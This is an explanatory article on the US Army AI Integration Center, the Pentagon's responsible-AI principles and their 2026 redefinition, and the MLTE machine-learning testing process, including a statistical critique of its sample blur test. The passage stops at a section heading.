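# The US Army AI Integration Center in Pentagon debates on responsible military AI

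## The Army centre and the Pentagon's rules on AI

The Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C), at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, coordinates the US Army's work on artificial intelligence, trains soldiers and civilian staff in it, and builds prototypes. The Army created it in 2018 as the Army AI Task Force, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) was just beginning to organise its own AI work and had no ethical principles specifically for AI. The Secretary of Defense adopted five such principles in February 2020. Officials later turned them into a strategy, and in 2026 a new Secretary redefined what "responsible AI" means in the department. Members of the centre spoke publicly about these rules and worked on software that had to satisfy them. It is harder to establish how far they influenced the rules, since the centre sat several levels below the officials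 who wrote them.

### From task force to integration center

Mark Esper, then Secretary of the Army, set up the task force, according to *Army Creating New Artificial Intelligence-Focused Occupational Specialty and Officer Field* (2025). It was part of Army Futures Command, a headquarters in Austin, Texas, that the Army had founded the same year to run its modernisation. The task force selected Carnegie Mellon University as its hub in December 2018, Nagel (2018) reported for the university in *Army AI Task Force Selects Carnegie Mellon as New Hub*. The Army activated the task force there on 1 February 2019. The university expected the task force to bring in other leading universities and private companies, and to work closely with the Army's research laboratory.

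The task force started small. Sheftick (2019), in *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward*, counted five Army officers and two Army employees in offices at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, plus five university staff who ran a network of partner institutions. Nine universities had signed formal agreements by then. In March 2019, Kimmons (2019), in *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems*, described the first pilot projects, which aimed to speed up security clearances and to analyse imagery. By October the team was also working on software to recognise military vehicles in pictures, an application to alert helicopter crews when maintenance was due, and an algorithm to help personnel managers match officers to posts.

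By October 2021 the task force had its present name and a wider job. Park (2021) wrote in *Army's Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications* that AI2C led and integrated the Army's AI strategy and drew up technical roadmaps for the teams in charge of each modernisation priority. For one of those teams, it turned a concept into a working system in ten months, in time for Project Convergence 2020, a large Army experiment. Park, an Army captain at the centre, was writing for the Army's own news service, and the article is promotional in tone but still useful on the centre's formal brief. The Army AI strategy behind the centre's work had five lines of effort, and the fifth was to ensure the ethical implementation and use of AI.

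Training is the best documented part of the centre's work. Twenty officers and five civilians began a two-year master's degree at Carnegie Mellon in August 2020, according to the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Welcomes Inaugural Class of AI Scholars*. A shorter course trained technicians in twelve months. The U.S. Army's *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates* reports that graduates of both programmes went to work at AI2C, so the centre was in effect training its own workforce. Some of the centre's staff also worked in the field. A photograph in the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) shows soldiers from the centre and from a cavalry squadron flying test drones and fixing software at an exercise in Germany in March 2024.

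Brigadier General Matthew Easley was the centre's first director and still held the post in August 2020. Easley kept an office near the Pentagon, while the deputy director, Colonel Douglas Matty, ran the operation in Pittsburgh. Matty directed the centre from September 2020 to December 2022, and in 2025 headed the department-wide AI office as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Colonel Isaac Faber was director in October 2024, when The Washington Times (2024) quoted Faber telling an industry summit that AI is "an academic field of research" and not a product. The dates of Faber's tenure are less clear, and no successor's name appears to be public.

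David Barnes, an Army colonel who taught philosophy and English at the military academy at West Point, became the centre's ethics officer. In October 2019 Sheftick described him as a professor partway through a "sort of sabbatical" with the task force, looking at ethical issues in AI, but did not call him an ethics officer. Barnes was therefore working with the task force some months before the Pentagon had ethical principles for AI.

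The centre's present position is unclear. In October 2025 the Army merged Army Futures Command with its Training and Doctrine Command (Edwards, 2025, *Army Futures Command, TRADOC Merge to Form T2COM*), and no public document appears to show where AI2C went. The resulting Transformation and Training Command held its activation ceremony in Austin on 2 October (Borgeson, 2025, *Transformation and Training Command activated*). AI2C was active that summer, as a copy of its open call for research proposals on the procurement database HigherGov (2025) was updated on 31 July. In August Joseph Welch, deputy to the head of Army Futures Command, was still counting on the centre to spread a general understanding of AI through the Army (FedTech, 2025).

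After the merger, the new command announced plans for the Army Software Factory, a sister unit in Austin that trains soldiers to write software. Fath (2026), in *Army & ACC*, reported a ten-year partnership with a local college in January 2026. No comparable announcement for AI2C has come to light. The centre may plausibly have moved to the Futures and Concepts Command, which the U.S. Army activated under the new headquarters in February 2026. That command has more than 25,000 people and is responsible for experiments, but placing AI2C there is a guess based on its duties. The Army may instead have closed the centre, renamed it, or left it running without a press release.

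### The five principles

The principles were first proposed by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technologists, executives and academics that advises the Secretary of Defense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, then chaired it. The board approved its proposal on 31 October 2019, and in February 2020 Esper, by then Secretary of Defense, adopted a revised version for the whole department. Esper had also founded the task force, though this is not evidence that one decision led to the other.

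Under the adopted text, military AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The task force's software for recognising vehicles in images can illustrate what an engineer would have to do to meet each of these abstract requirements.

Responsibility, as the Pentagon defines it, requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care and to remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI. An engineer on the vehicle recogniser would need to know who is answerable for it at each stage, and to design the display so that this person has enough information to judge a result before acting on it.

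AI is equitable if its makers have taken deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. If nearly all the training images came from deserts, for example, the software might mistake farm trucks for military ones in a snowy village, putting the people who live there at risk. Engineers need to look for such gaps in the data and measure error rates separately for different places and conditions.

Traceability requires that the relevant personnel understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation can be audited. In practice, this means recording where the images came from, who labelled them, and which version of the model is running on which vehicle. Without these records, an investigator looking into a misidentification a year later has little evidence to work from.

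A reliable system has explicit, well-defined uses, and its makers test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. The engineer must write down what the recogniser is for, such as daylight images from a drone below a certain height, then test it under those conditions and again after each update to the model. A good score on a laboratory benchmark would not meet the standard if soldiers used the software at night.

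Governable AI does what its designers intended and can detect and avoid unintended consequences. Its operators can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. Designers need to build these abilities into the system's architecture, because monitoring and an off switch are difficult to add later.

Esper's version was softer than the board's in a few places. The board wanted the department to "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people, while the adopted text uses "minimize". The board made human beings responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development and use, but the final text omits outcomes. The board also specified "human or automated" disengagement of a misbehaving system, which drew attention to the possibility that a machine might have to shut itself down faster than a person could. The adopted principle requires the ability to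 disengage such a system but does not specify whether a person or a machine would do it.

The principles cover combat and non-combat uses and add to existing law, including the law of war. They are department policy, so a Secretary can change them without asking Congress. They set no numerical thresholds. They don't specify how much bias is too much or how much understanding is "appropriate", and leave those questions to later guidance and to the people building each system.

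### From principles to a strategy

For more than a year the Pentagon had ethical principles for AI but no department-wide plan for carrying them out. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks issued a memo on implementing responsible AI, the department's name for putting the principles into practice when it designs, buys, tests and uses AI. The memo reaffirmed the five principles and set out six tenets to organise the work. The Responsible AI strategy of June 2022 then gave each tenet a goal, a list of tasks and offices to carry them out.

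The tenets concern the institution more than the software. The first, governance, means clear oversight and accountability across the department and within each service. Under "warfighter trust", Hicks grouped training with test and evaluation, the military's process for checking whether a system meets its requirements and works in the field. The reasoning is that soldiers should rely on a system only as far as the evidence supports. A tenet on the product and acquisition lifecycle applies the principles to engineering, risk management and contracts. Requirements validation applies them to the formal statements of what a new system must do, before anyone builds it. The fifth tenet is a responsible AI "ecosystem", by which Hicks meant cooperation with allies, universities and industry. The sixth is a workforce that understands the technology.

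AI2C's work overlapped with several of these tenets. It trained a workforce, was based at a university, and helped develop a testing tool. But the task force had been sending officers to Carnegie Mellon since 2020, before Hicks wrote the memo. The overlap alone therefore cannot show that the strategy directed the centre's work or that the work inspired the strategy.

### Who decides what

The Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary issue military AI policy for the whole department. Below them is a central AI office that has changed its name and its place in the hierarchy several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) traces these changes. In June 2018 the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) under its Chief Information Officer to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year.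 In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Hicks ordered the creation of a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which reported directly to her. A February 2022 memo extended the new office's role beyond coordination by giving it the lead in "strategy development and policy formulation" for data and AI.

AI2C was outside this office, in the Army's own chain of command. Matty told Sheftick that the task force's charter required it to support the JAIC, and Park wrote that the centre's research informed the Pentagon's wider AI efforts. Both roles were advisory. The centre could recommend, demonstrate and put policy into practice within the Army, but neither account mentions any power to make rules for the Pentagon or to bind the Navy or the Air Force.

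The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a federally funded research centre that Carnegie Mellon runs for the Pentagon. Its staff worked with AI2C on MLTE, a process and software tool for testing machine-learning systems, and wrote guidance on applying the principles.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Once activated, these weapons can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a human to approve every shot.

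### The 2026 redefinition

The arrangement that Hicks built began to change in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service called this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the JAIC, said the force would take the move to mean that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected closer ties between research and deployment.

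The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has also called itself since September 2025, made a larger change when it issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The five principles and Directive 3000.09 are policy rather than statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive them.

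Under a heading about clarifying responsible AI, Hegseth rejected models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He also told the CDAO to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth went further in a speech that month, declaring, "Gone are the days of equitable AI". He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful" systems that the department uses securely and within the law.

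Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention ethical use of AI. The strategy neither rescinds nor names the 2020 principles. In his speech, Hegseth plainly repudiated the word "equitable", at least as he understands it. But the original principle concerned unintended bias, such as a recogniser that fails in snow, which is a military problem under any Secretary. The new definition has no evident counterpart to traceability or to the off switch. Yet in a public account of its mission that dates from after the strategy, the CDAO still promised secure and responsible systems and described people as "the ultimate decision-makers". The 2020 principles may therefore remain formally in place, but with much less influence.

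In the strategy, Hegseth also ordered each service chief to name an AI Integration Lead within 30 days to work with the CDAO on fitting AI into the way the service fights. The strategy does not mention AI2C, which the Army had given a similar job.

On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). President Trump had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of the technology, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), and the office's programmes continue. Less is now public about who runs them. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found that the office's redesigned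 website names only its chief, Cameron Stanley, and Stanley's deputy, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not describe the other senior posts.

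## Ethics at every stage, and the case for speed

In 2019, before the Pentagon had adopted its ethical principles, the leaders of the Army's AI task force argued that engineers should deal with ethics from a system's first design onwards. The Department of War's strategy of January 2026 puts speed first and treats much of the department's review process as an obstacle. The task force wanted speed too, so the disagreement is narrower than either side's language suggests. It is mainly about whether early checks delay useful systems or prevent longer delays and worse failures later.

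### From concept to fielding

In an interview with The Washington Times (2019) that September, Matty, then the task force's deputy director, said ethical considerations had to run "from concept all the way through development, all the way to fielding". Treating them as an afterthought, he said, would leave a gap open to "exploitation from the friendly side, or potentially others".

Matty did not explain what he meant by exploitation from the friendly side, but he may have been thinking of a unit that uses a system in a way its makers never intended. For example, if nobody decides at the outset that the task force's vehicle recogniser is for sorting images and not for choosing targets, a unit could later connect it to a weapon without anyone having tested it for that. The "others" are presumably adversaries who find a weakness the designers did not look for. On this reading, ethics is partly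 a matter of security, and Matty offered it as a way to build a better weapon or tool, not as a reason to hold back. In the same interview, he said it was a mistake to separate the technology from the mission.

Seven months earlier, less than two weeks after the Army activated the task force, Easley, the director, had told a workshop of military analysts that AI systems were likely to be "trusted with increasing levels of autonomy and decision making", according to the U.S. Army's *Easley shares thoughts on artificial intelligence autonomy for defense* (2019). He said this would bring economic, military, ethical and privacy challenges, but he did not propose a limit on autonomy. Later that year he wanted AI in the whole range of Army equipment, including the fire control systems that aim weapons, according to AUSA's *Artificial Intelligence Key to Army Modernization*.

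In March 2019 he told Kimmons that many people want a clear answer from a machine, but an AI system may be only 80 percent confident about what it has detected. Operators would need training to interpret such results and to recognise when an enemy was feeding the system false information. Part of the remedy he had in mind was for engineers to update algorithms during combat, in close to real time, so that soldiers would not be stuck with a model the enemy had learned to fool.

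As director, Matty talked more about trust and training. He compared the Army's AI technicians to master gunners, the soldiers who advise commanders on a vehicle's weapons and train its crews. The technicians would teach soldiers to use AI and recognise whether the data feeding it was in good order. In remarks reported in GovernmentCIO Media's *Army Focusing AI Deployment Around Leadership, Culture of Trust*, he said he wanted soldiers to be "comfortable" with AI and to understand how it worked. These aims can conflict, since a soldier who understands a weak system well should be uncomfortable with it.

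Faber's known public remarks are about adoption. In October 2024, according to The Washington Times, he said that AI researchers had little interest in practical uses, so the military needed a "translation layer" to turn their work into something useful. IDGA's conference programme, *Colonel Isaac Faber*, lists his session on speeding up the development and adoption of AI, covering topics such as infrastructure and workforce skills. Ethics does not come up in either place, but two appearances are too few to establish his views on it, and by then the centre had a specialist on the subject.

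### Barnes and the Army's draft strategy

That specialist was Barnes, who advised the Army on ethics, law and policy in the design, development, testing and use of AI. A biography from about 2020, hosted by GovExec, says he also assisted the JAIC, the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up to study the technology. It lists him as a senior adviser to the JAIC's subcommittee on responsible AI. AIoT Digital Forums' *David Barnes* (2022), a speaker profile for an industry event, makes the stronger claim that he was "directly contributing to the development of the DoD AI Ethical Principles".

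Speakers usually supply their own biographies, and these do not specify what help Barnes gave. It could have been a draft, a set of comments or a single meeting. His contribution is plausible because he was already with the task force when the board approved its proposal, but an acknowledgement in the board's or the commission's own reports would be much better evidence than a profile.

Barnes regarded the principles as a starting point. PRIO's *David M. Barnes* calls them "aspirational" and says he studies how to put them into practice throughout the life of a system. By February 2024 he was working on this for the Army. DefenseScoop's *Army strategizes to promote 'responsible AI' adoption* reports that he told a defence symposium his team was writing a responsible AI strategy with four lines of effort.

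One line of effort was the workforce. The Army needed experts in responsible AI and had to work out what everyone else should know, "from the youngest private up to the secretary". A second was closer collaboration with the rest of government, universities and industry. The third was governance. Barnes raised the possibility of a Responsible AI Board but had not settled where it would sit in the Army's leadership. The fourth, a major focus for his own team, was to turn existing principles into metrics and better risk assessments for particular uses of AI. MLTE, the testing tool the centre developed with the SEI, was one possible source of these metrics.

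Barnes also criticized the Pentagon. He said the department took "a somewhat narrow focus on what responsible AI is", so it "becomes an afterthought". Matty had used the same word for the same danger in 2019. Barnes, the Army's own ethics officer, thought the Pentagon had not avoided the problem four years after adopting its principles.

Barnes expected that the draft "probably won't ever be published as its own strategy". He wanted responsible AI built into the Army's next general AI strategy, because a separate ethics document is easy to ignore. But if the Army never publishes the draft, outsiders cannot compare it with what the Army later adopts, and officials can drop parts of it without explaining why.

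Barnes set out his ideas in more detail a month later, in a talk to the Defense Health Board, an advisory panel on military medicine. His slides, *Some AI Considerations* (Barnes, 2024), present an "Army RAI Framework" that includes workforce, partnership and governance, along with seven checks spread over the design, development, deployment and use of a system.

A team would begin by estimating the project's risk. It would then study the intended use and choose its measures of success, including measures of responsible AI. Before seeing the vehicle recogniser's score, for instance, the team would have to decide how many farm trucks mistaken for military vehicles it could tolerate. Setting the limit early makes it harder to accept whatever the model achieves. Once the team had a trained model, it would compare the results with its measures. The system would go through a deployment assessment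 with a legal review before fielding. After fielding, the last three checks would cover whether users had received a complete product, what they reported back, and whether the system still worked as it should.

Barnes said officials needed to understand "the choices, assumptions, simplifications, and trade-offs" made by a system's designers, but not every step of machine learning. His list of risks included inadequate testing and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. He also listed public fear of AI, so he considered excessive distrust a problem too.

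No later version of the draft appears to be public. The closest follow-up is a survey of the Army and nine other parts of the department by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps towards doing so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the results. The Army may therefore have some version of Barnes's board, but the count alone does not prove that it does, or that the board came from his draft.

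Barnes's position in 2024 is somewhat unclear. DefenseScoop described him as deputy head of English and philosophy at West Point, but according to the 2022 profile he had already retired from the Army after nearly 32 years. His slides list him as a retired brigadier general at AI2C, and a company in his name holds the copyright. DefenseScoop probably relied on an old biography, and Barnes may have been working for the centre as a civilian or a contractor.

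### The case for speed

The argument for speed starts with the soldiers who may die while officials review a system that would help them find an enemy or avoid an ambush. The Army made a version of this argument when it activated the task force in 2019. Military representatives at the ceremony said that adversaries were already developing AI and that work with universities was needed to minimise American casualties, according to WITF's *CMU, U.S. Army Partner To Create AI For Future Wars* (2019). Esper said at the ceremony that AI would let soldiers "think and act faster on the battlefield".

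War and technology have both sped up since then. *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) reports that Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, pointed to the "robot-on-robot front line" in Ukraine and the hundreds of billions of dollars that four American companies were investing in AI. He said the Pentagon was just catching up. On this view, a department that takes two years to approve a model will field one that is two years out of date, against an enemy who has changed tactics several times since.

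In the strategy, Hegseth wrote that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day" and ordered the CDAO to get the newest ones to users within 30 days of public release. If newer models really are more robust, an old model that has passed every review may be more dangerous than a new one that has not. He also wanted operators to try out AI in the field, with "feedback within days not years". Michael similarly said that office workers would learn to use the tools once they had them. Some faults only show up in use. For example, a laboratory may miss ways that enemies could spoof the software, which was Easley's concern.

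A defender of speed could also point to the record of the slower approach. Michael told DefenseScoop in *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* (2025) that the CDAO "wasn't moving to capability" and so lost many of its good engineers. Bot Mutiny, citing the GAO report, noted that 29 of the Responsible AI strategy's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete by April 2026, nearly four years after the strategy came out. Unfinished guidance protects nobody, and the systems it would have delayed might have done some good.

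The argument's weakness is that it applies one rule to very different kinds of AI. Hegseth launched seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. One gives chatbots to the department's three million staff. Another develops AI agents for battle management, including "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. When a chatbot drafts a bad memo, its user can usually spot and correct the mistake, so quick release and quick feedback make sense. A strike on the wrong truck cannot be undone, and the operator may never learn of the mistake. When Michael gave examples of AI for warfighting in December 2025, he named logistics, planning, modelling and simulation, where the case for speed is much easier to make.

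Barnes wanted to measure the risks of each use. The Department of War strategy instead calls for measuring deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, and makes the last two the main basis for future funding. Heavy usage is poor evidence of accuracy if automation bias is common. Effect on the mission is a better measure because it should in principle reflect failures, but the strategy leaves the CDAO to define it.

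Hegseth did order one new test of the models themselves. The CDAO had 90 days to produce a benchmark for "objectivity", which would be a primary criterion for buying models. He also gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, the kind of demand at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interpreted this as a decision to hold AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force, and no higher one. The law of war, which supporters might say is already demanding, governs what commanders do with a weapon more than how engineers label their data, while the five principles were meant to cover both.

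Officials also defended the CDAO's move under Michael in August 2025 as a way to work faster. CDAO (2025) announced that the move would help the department adopt commercial AI rapidly. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had allowed it "to move much more quickly", though he was judging his own office. The Congressional Research Service mentions a less encouraging precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said the arrangement "impeded its influence". Congress later made the unit's director report directly to the Secretary.

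In November 2026 the CDAO was renamed the Super Intelligence Office, whose job is to put tools in soldiers' hands "at speed and scale", according to Newsroom America. That month Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent who directed the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and intelligence. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, objected that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Hegseth's own method depends on single accountable leaders, and Congress and the public cannot hold a leader to account without knowing who it is, even if the name is well known inside the department.

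### Matty at the head of the CDAO

Matty's career connects the two positions. In April 2025 the Trump administration made him head of the CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *Former Army AI leader tapped as Pentagon's next CDAO*. Around that time, defence officials still presented speed and ethics as complementary. One panellist in Air University's *Defense Officials Outline AI's Strategic Role in National Security* described new federal guidance as a shift "from risk aversion toward accelerated, safe adoption".

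The office he took over had a responsible AI unit under its deputy for policy, according to a February 2025 organisation chart (CDAO, 2025). DefenseScoop found from fiscal 2026 budget documents that the office's technology directorate no longer existed, and senior leaders and engineers left throughout the year. Michael blamed the departures on slow delivery, while Vincent connected them with President Trump's cuts to the federal workforce, and both may be right.

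In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models. About a week later, news came that Matty was leaving the CDAO, which he had led for about eight months, to work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme. His official Department of War biography, *Douglas "Doug" Matty*, describes his CDAO job as leading the "acceleration" of the department's adoption of data and AI, and does not mention ethics.

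This is weak evidence that Matty had changed his mind. A short biography doesn't show how he ran the office, and he was already leaving three weeks before Hegseth signed the strategy. His superiors made the larger decisions of 2025, including the office's move under Michael. His time there does suggest that a belief in ethics from concept to fielding was no obstacle to getting a job defined by speed.

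### Where the two views conflict

Speed was part of the centre's purpose from the start. In 2021 Park promoted it as a place that accelerated AI development. The Responsible AI strategy of 2022 also promised faster adoption. According to GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, the idea was that responsible AI would build trust, and that people would hesitate less to use systems they trusted. CDAO officials told GAO that their Responsible AI Division had the task of accelerating adoption through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring.

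Hegseth, by contrast, saw "blockers" in testing and certification. He did not propose to abolish either, and some procedures surely do waste time. But calling a check a blocker implies that removing it saves time, whereas Matty and Barnes held that skipping an early check only moves the problem to a later stage, where it is harder to fix. Which view is right probably depends on the check. Agreeing on what the vehicle recogniser is for might take an afternoon and save months of work on the wrong data, while a third office's signature on the same test report might add nothing. None of these officials published figures on how long the checks took or how many faults they caught, so the argument is hard to settle.

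The 30-day target can conflict with Barnes's framework. Because each new model can fail in new ways, the framework would require engineers to check it against their measures again and reassess it before deployment. A team with automatic tests and good records might manage that in a month. A team that relies on field trials and paper reviews would have to miss the deadline or skip the checks, and the Department of War strategy measures only whether teams meet the deadline.

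### Whether the five principles still apply

The principles appear to remain in force. Nine months after Hegseth's strategy, GAO still defined responsible AI as the approach that implements them, and listed the strategy as the latest in a series of documents that began in 2019. GAO said Hegseth had "clarified" the term, and did not treat the principles as cancelled. The Pentagon also accepted GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for its Responsible AI Working Council and to address the programme's staff shortage, which suggests that it had not abolished the programme.

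Hegseth's redefinition of responsible AI, which Lopez reported was "effective immediately", counts against this. His order to align existing guidance with the strategy set no date, and no revised principles seem to have followed. But staff have good reason to think the Secretary will not enforce the "equitable" principle.

Enforcement was already weak. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the CDAO had filled only three of its ten responsible AI posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny adds that the ten included an AI ethicist, and that the office told GAO it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganised. The Marine Corps said that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary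 models, which directly hinders traceability. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) concluded from the same GAO report that compliance was inconsistent.

GAO examined one use of AI in each of ten organisations, out of 378 uses the department had reported, so its findings can't be generalised to the whole department. But they show that the neglect began before Hegseth's strategy. The working council stopped meeting in late 2024, under the previous administration, and officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. It met again in August 2025, while Matty was in charge.

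## Trust earned through testing

While the Pentagon struggled to staff its responsible AI office, engineers in Pittsburgh worked on the narrower problem of how to show that a particular AI system is good enough for a particular job. They held that a system deserves trust only when evidence shows that it meets written requirements. The goal is usually called calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. In 2022 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held a workshop on a similar idea, justified confidence in AI.

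Most machine-learning tests fall well short of this. Developers typically set some data aside, run the finished model on it and report the share of correct answers. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the SEI, argues that such metrics are incomplete and that testing is often separated from the rest of a system's development. For example, a vehicle recogniser could score 95 percent in the laboratory and still be too slow for a moving drone.

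*Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models* (Lewis, 2024) traces many failures to wrong assumptions that people on the same project make about each other's work. In an SEI study of defence, government and industry projects, a lack of test cases and test data was one of the largest sources of these assumptions. Data scientists often had no requirements to test their models against, and the software engineers who had to install the models often did not know how to test a model.

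### How MLTE works

Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt") is a process and a free software tool meant to close this gap. Dotterrer, who was both a Carnegie Mellon student and a member of AI2C's staff, writes in *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE)* that it began among students and staff at the two institutions. The first paper on it, *MLTEing Models* by Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues (2023), had six authors: three from AI2C and one each from West Point's Army Cyber Institute, the SEI and Carnegie Mellon's faculty. They stated that the views were their own and not Army policy.

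The paper addresses three problems. The first is communication, since a data scientist may deliver an accurate model without knowing that the system needs an answer within a second. The second is documentation. Teams already had "model cards", short descriptions of a model and its known limits, but these did not cover the requirements the model was supposed to meet. The third is evidence. Existing software could produce many measurements but did not connect each one to a requirement, so a reader could not tell which measurements mattered or what value would have been too low.

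Maffey and colleagues proposed five steps:

1. The developers meet the people who will use or own the system and agree on accuracy goals and how to measure them.
2. The developers test the model internally, changing it and testing again until it beats an agreed baseline.
3. Both sides negotiate again, this time about what the whole system needs from the model, such as robustness, fairness or low running costs.
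4. The developers test the model against those requirements.
5. The software combines the requirements and the evidence in a report that people outside the team can read.

There are two negotiations because machine learning is experimental. At the start nobody knows how accurate the model can be, so detailed promises about it would be guesses. By the third step the team has a working model and can discuss the remaining details more realistically.

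In the fourth step, the team writes a specification, a list of the properties that the model must have. A property, such as "fast enough", is abstract and can be assessed in many ways. A measurement is a function that assesses something related to the property, such as the average time the model takes per image. A validator compares the measurement's output with an acceptable value or range, such as no more than half a second, and records the result. The report then lists each result beside the property it supports.

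This structure makes it harder to report a flattering number unrelated to any requirement, but it does not guarantee that the measurement suits the property. Someone in the negotiation has to recognize that an average delay of half a second can include an occasional delay of ten seconds, which might matter a great deal to a helicopter crew.

The process has changed since 2023. In the current documentation for MLTE, negotiation continues throughout development, and a "test case" combines the metric, the way to measure it and the condition for passing. Teams record their agreements on a Negotiation Card, which has fields for who will use the system, where the data came from, who labelled it and what could go wrong if the model makes a mistake.

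If a model fails to beat its baseline, the instructions tell the team to check whether anything on the card needs to change before retraining. This is sensible because the original goal is sometimes unrealistic, but it also lets a team lower the target after seeing the score. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer would need the earlier versions of the card and the reasons for each change.

### The flower example

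MLTE's developers illustrate the process with an app that identifies flowers for visitors to a garden and runs on small, cheap devices that the garden lends out. Like the app, a vehicle recogniser on a drone has to cope with varied surroundings, a weak computer and blurred pictures.

The team turns each vague requirement into a "quality attribute scenario", a statement in a fixed form that sets out what reaches the model, where it comes from, under what conditions, what the model should do, and how to measure success. For example, "The app should work everywhere" becomes a scenario in which the model receives a picture from the app during normal operations and identifies the flower correctly at least 90 percent of the time, wherever in the garden the visitor took the picture.

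To test this, the team measures accuracy separately in every section of the garden and requires at least 90 percent in each, because a model could reach 90 percent overall while failing in one section. Suppose the test set has 900 pictures from a rose garden and 100 from a pond, and the model gets 95 percent of the rose garden pictures right but only half of the pond pictures. It would score 90.5 percent overall but be too unreliable to use at the pond.

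However, each section needs enough pictures for its own score to be reliable. A model with a true accuracy of only 80 percent would still get at least 45 out of 50 pictures right about once in twenty tries. With a dozen sections of 50 pictures each, a weak section could easily go undetected.

Another scenario limits the model to 30 percent of the device's processor and 512 megabytes of memory. These limits are easy to check, and an accuracy score would never reveal a breach of them. The memory limit looks high, since MLTE's documentation gives 512 megabytes as the device's total memory, and the app and operating system need some of that too.

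The last scenario requires the model to identify blurred pictures as often as sharp ones. The developers chose to check this with a rank-sum test, which ranks the scores from both groups together and examines whether one group tends to rank lower. The test yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if blur had no effect. If the p-value is 0.05 or lower, the difference counts as significant and the model fails; otherwise it passes.

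The trouble is that failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. The test may simply have been too small. If each picture scores one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, the p-values, corrected for the many ties, come out like this:

| Pictures in each group | Sharp pictures correct | Blurred pictures correct | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 (90%) | 40 (80%) | 0.16 | Pass |
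| 200 | 180 (90%) | 160 (80%) | 0.005 | Fail |
| 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 8,900 (89%) | 0.02 | Fail |

In the first two rows, blur doubles the error rate from 10 to 20 percent, but the model passes when the team tests it on only 50 pictures of each kind. In the third row, blur barely changes the error rate, but the model fails because the team tested it on many more pictures. A contractor who wanted the model to pass would therefore collect as little data as possible.

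A better test would set the largest drop the users could accept, say five percentage points, and pass the model only if the data ruled out anything bigger. With 50 pictures in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 24, so the model fails. With 200, the interval is a loss of roughly 3 to 17 points, and the model still fails. With 10,000, the loss is at most about 2 points and the model passes. Engineers call this a non-inferiority test, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

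Teams using MLTE write their own passing conditions, so they don't have to use the weaker test. But the tool includes a catalogue of sample tests for developers to reuse, so a flawed example could spread. Choosing the five-point margin is harder, because statistics can't determine how many extra mistakes are tolerable when the pictures show trucks instead of flowers.

### What is known about whether it works

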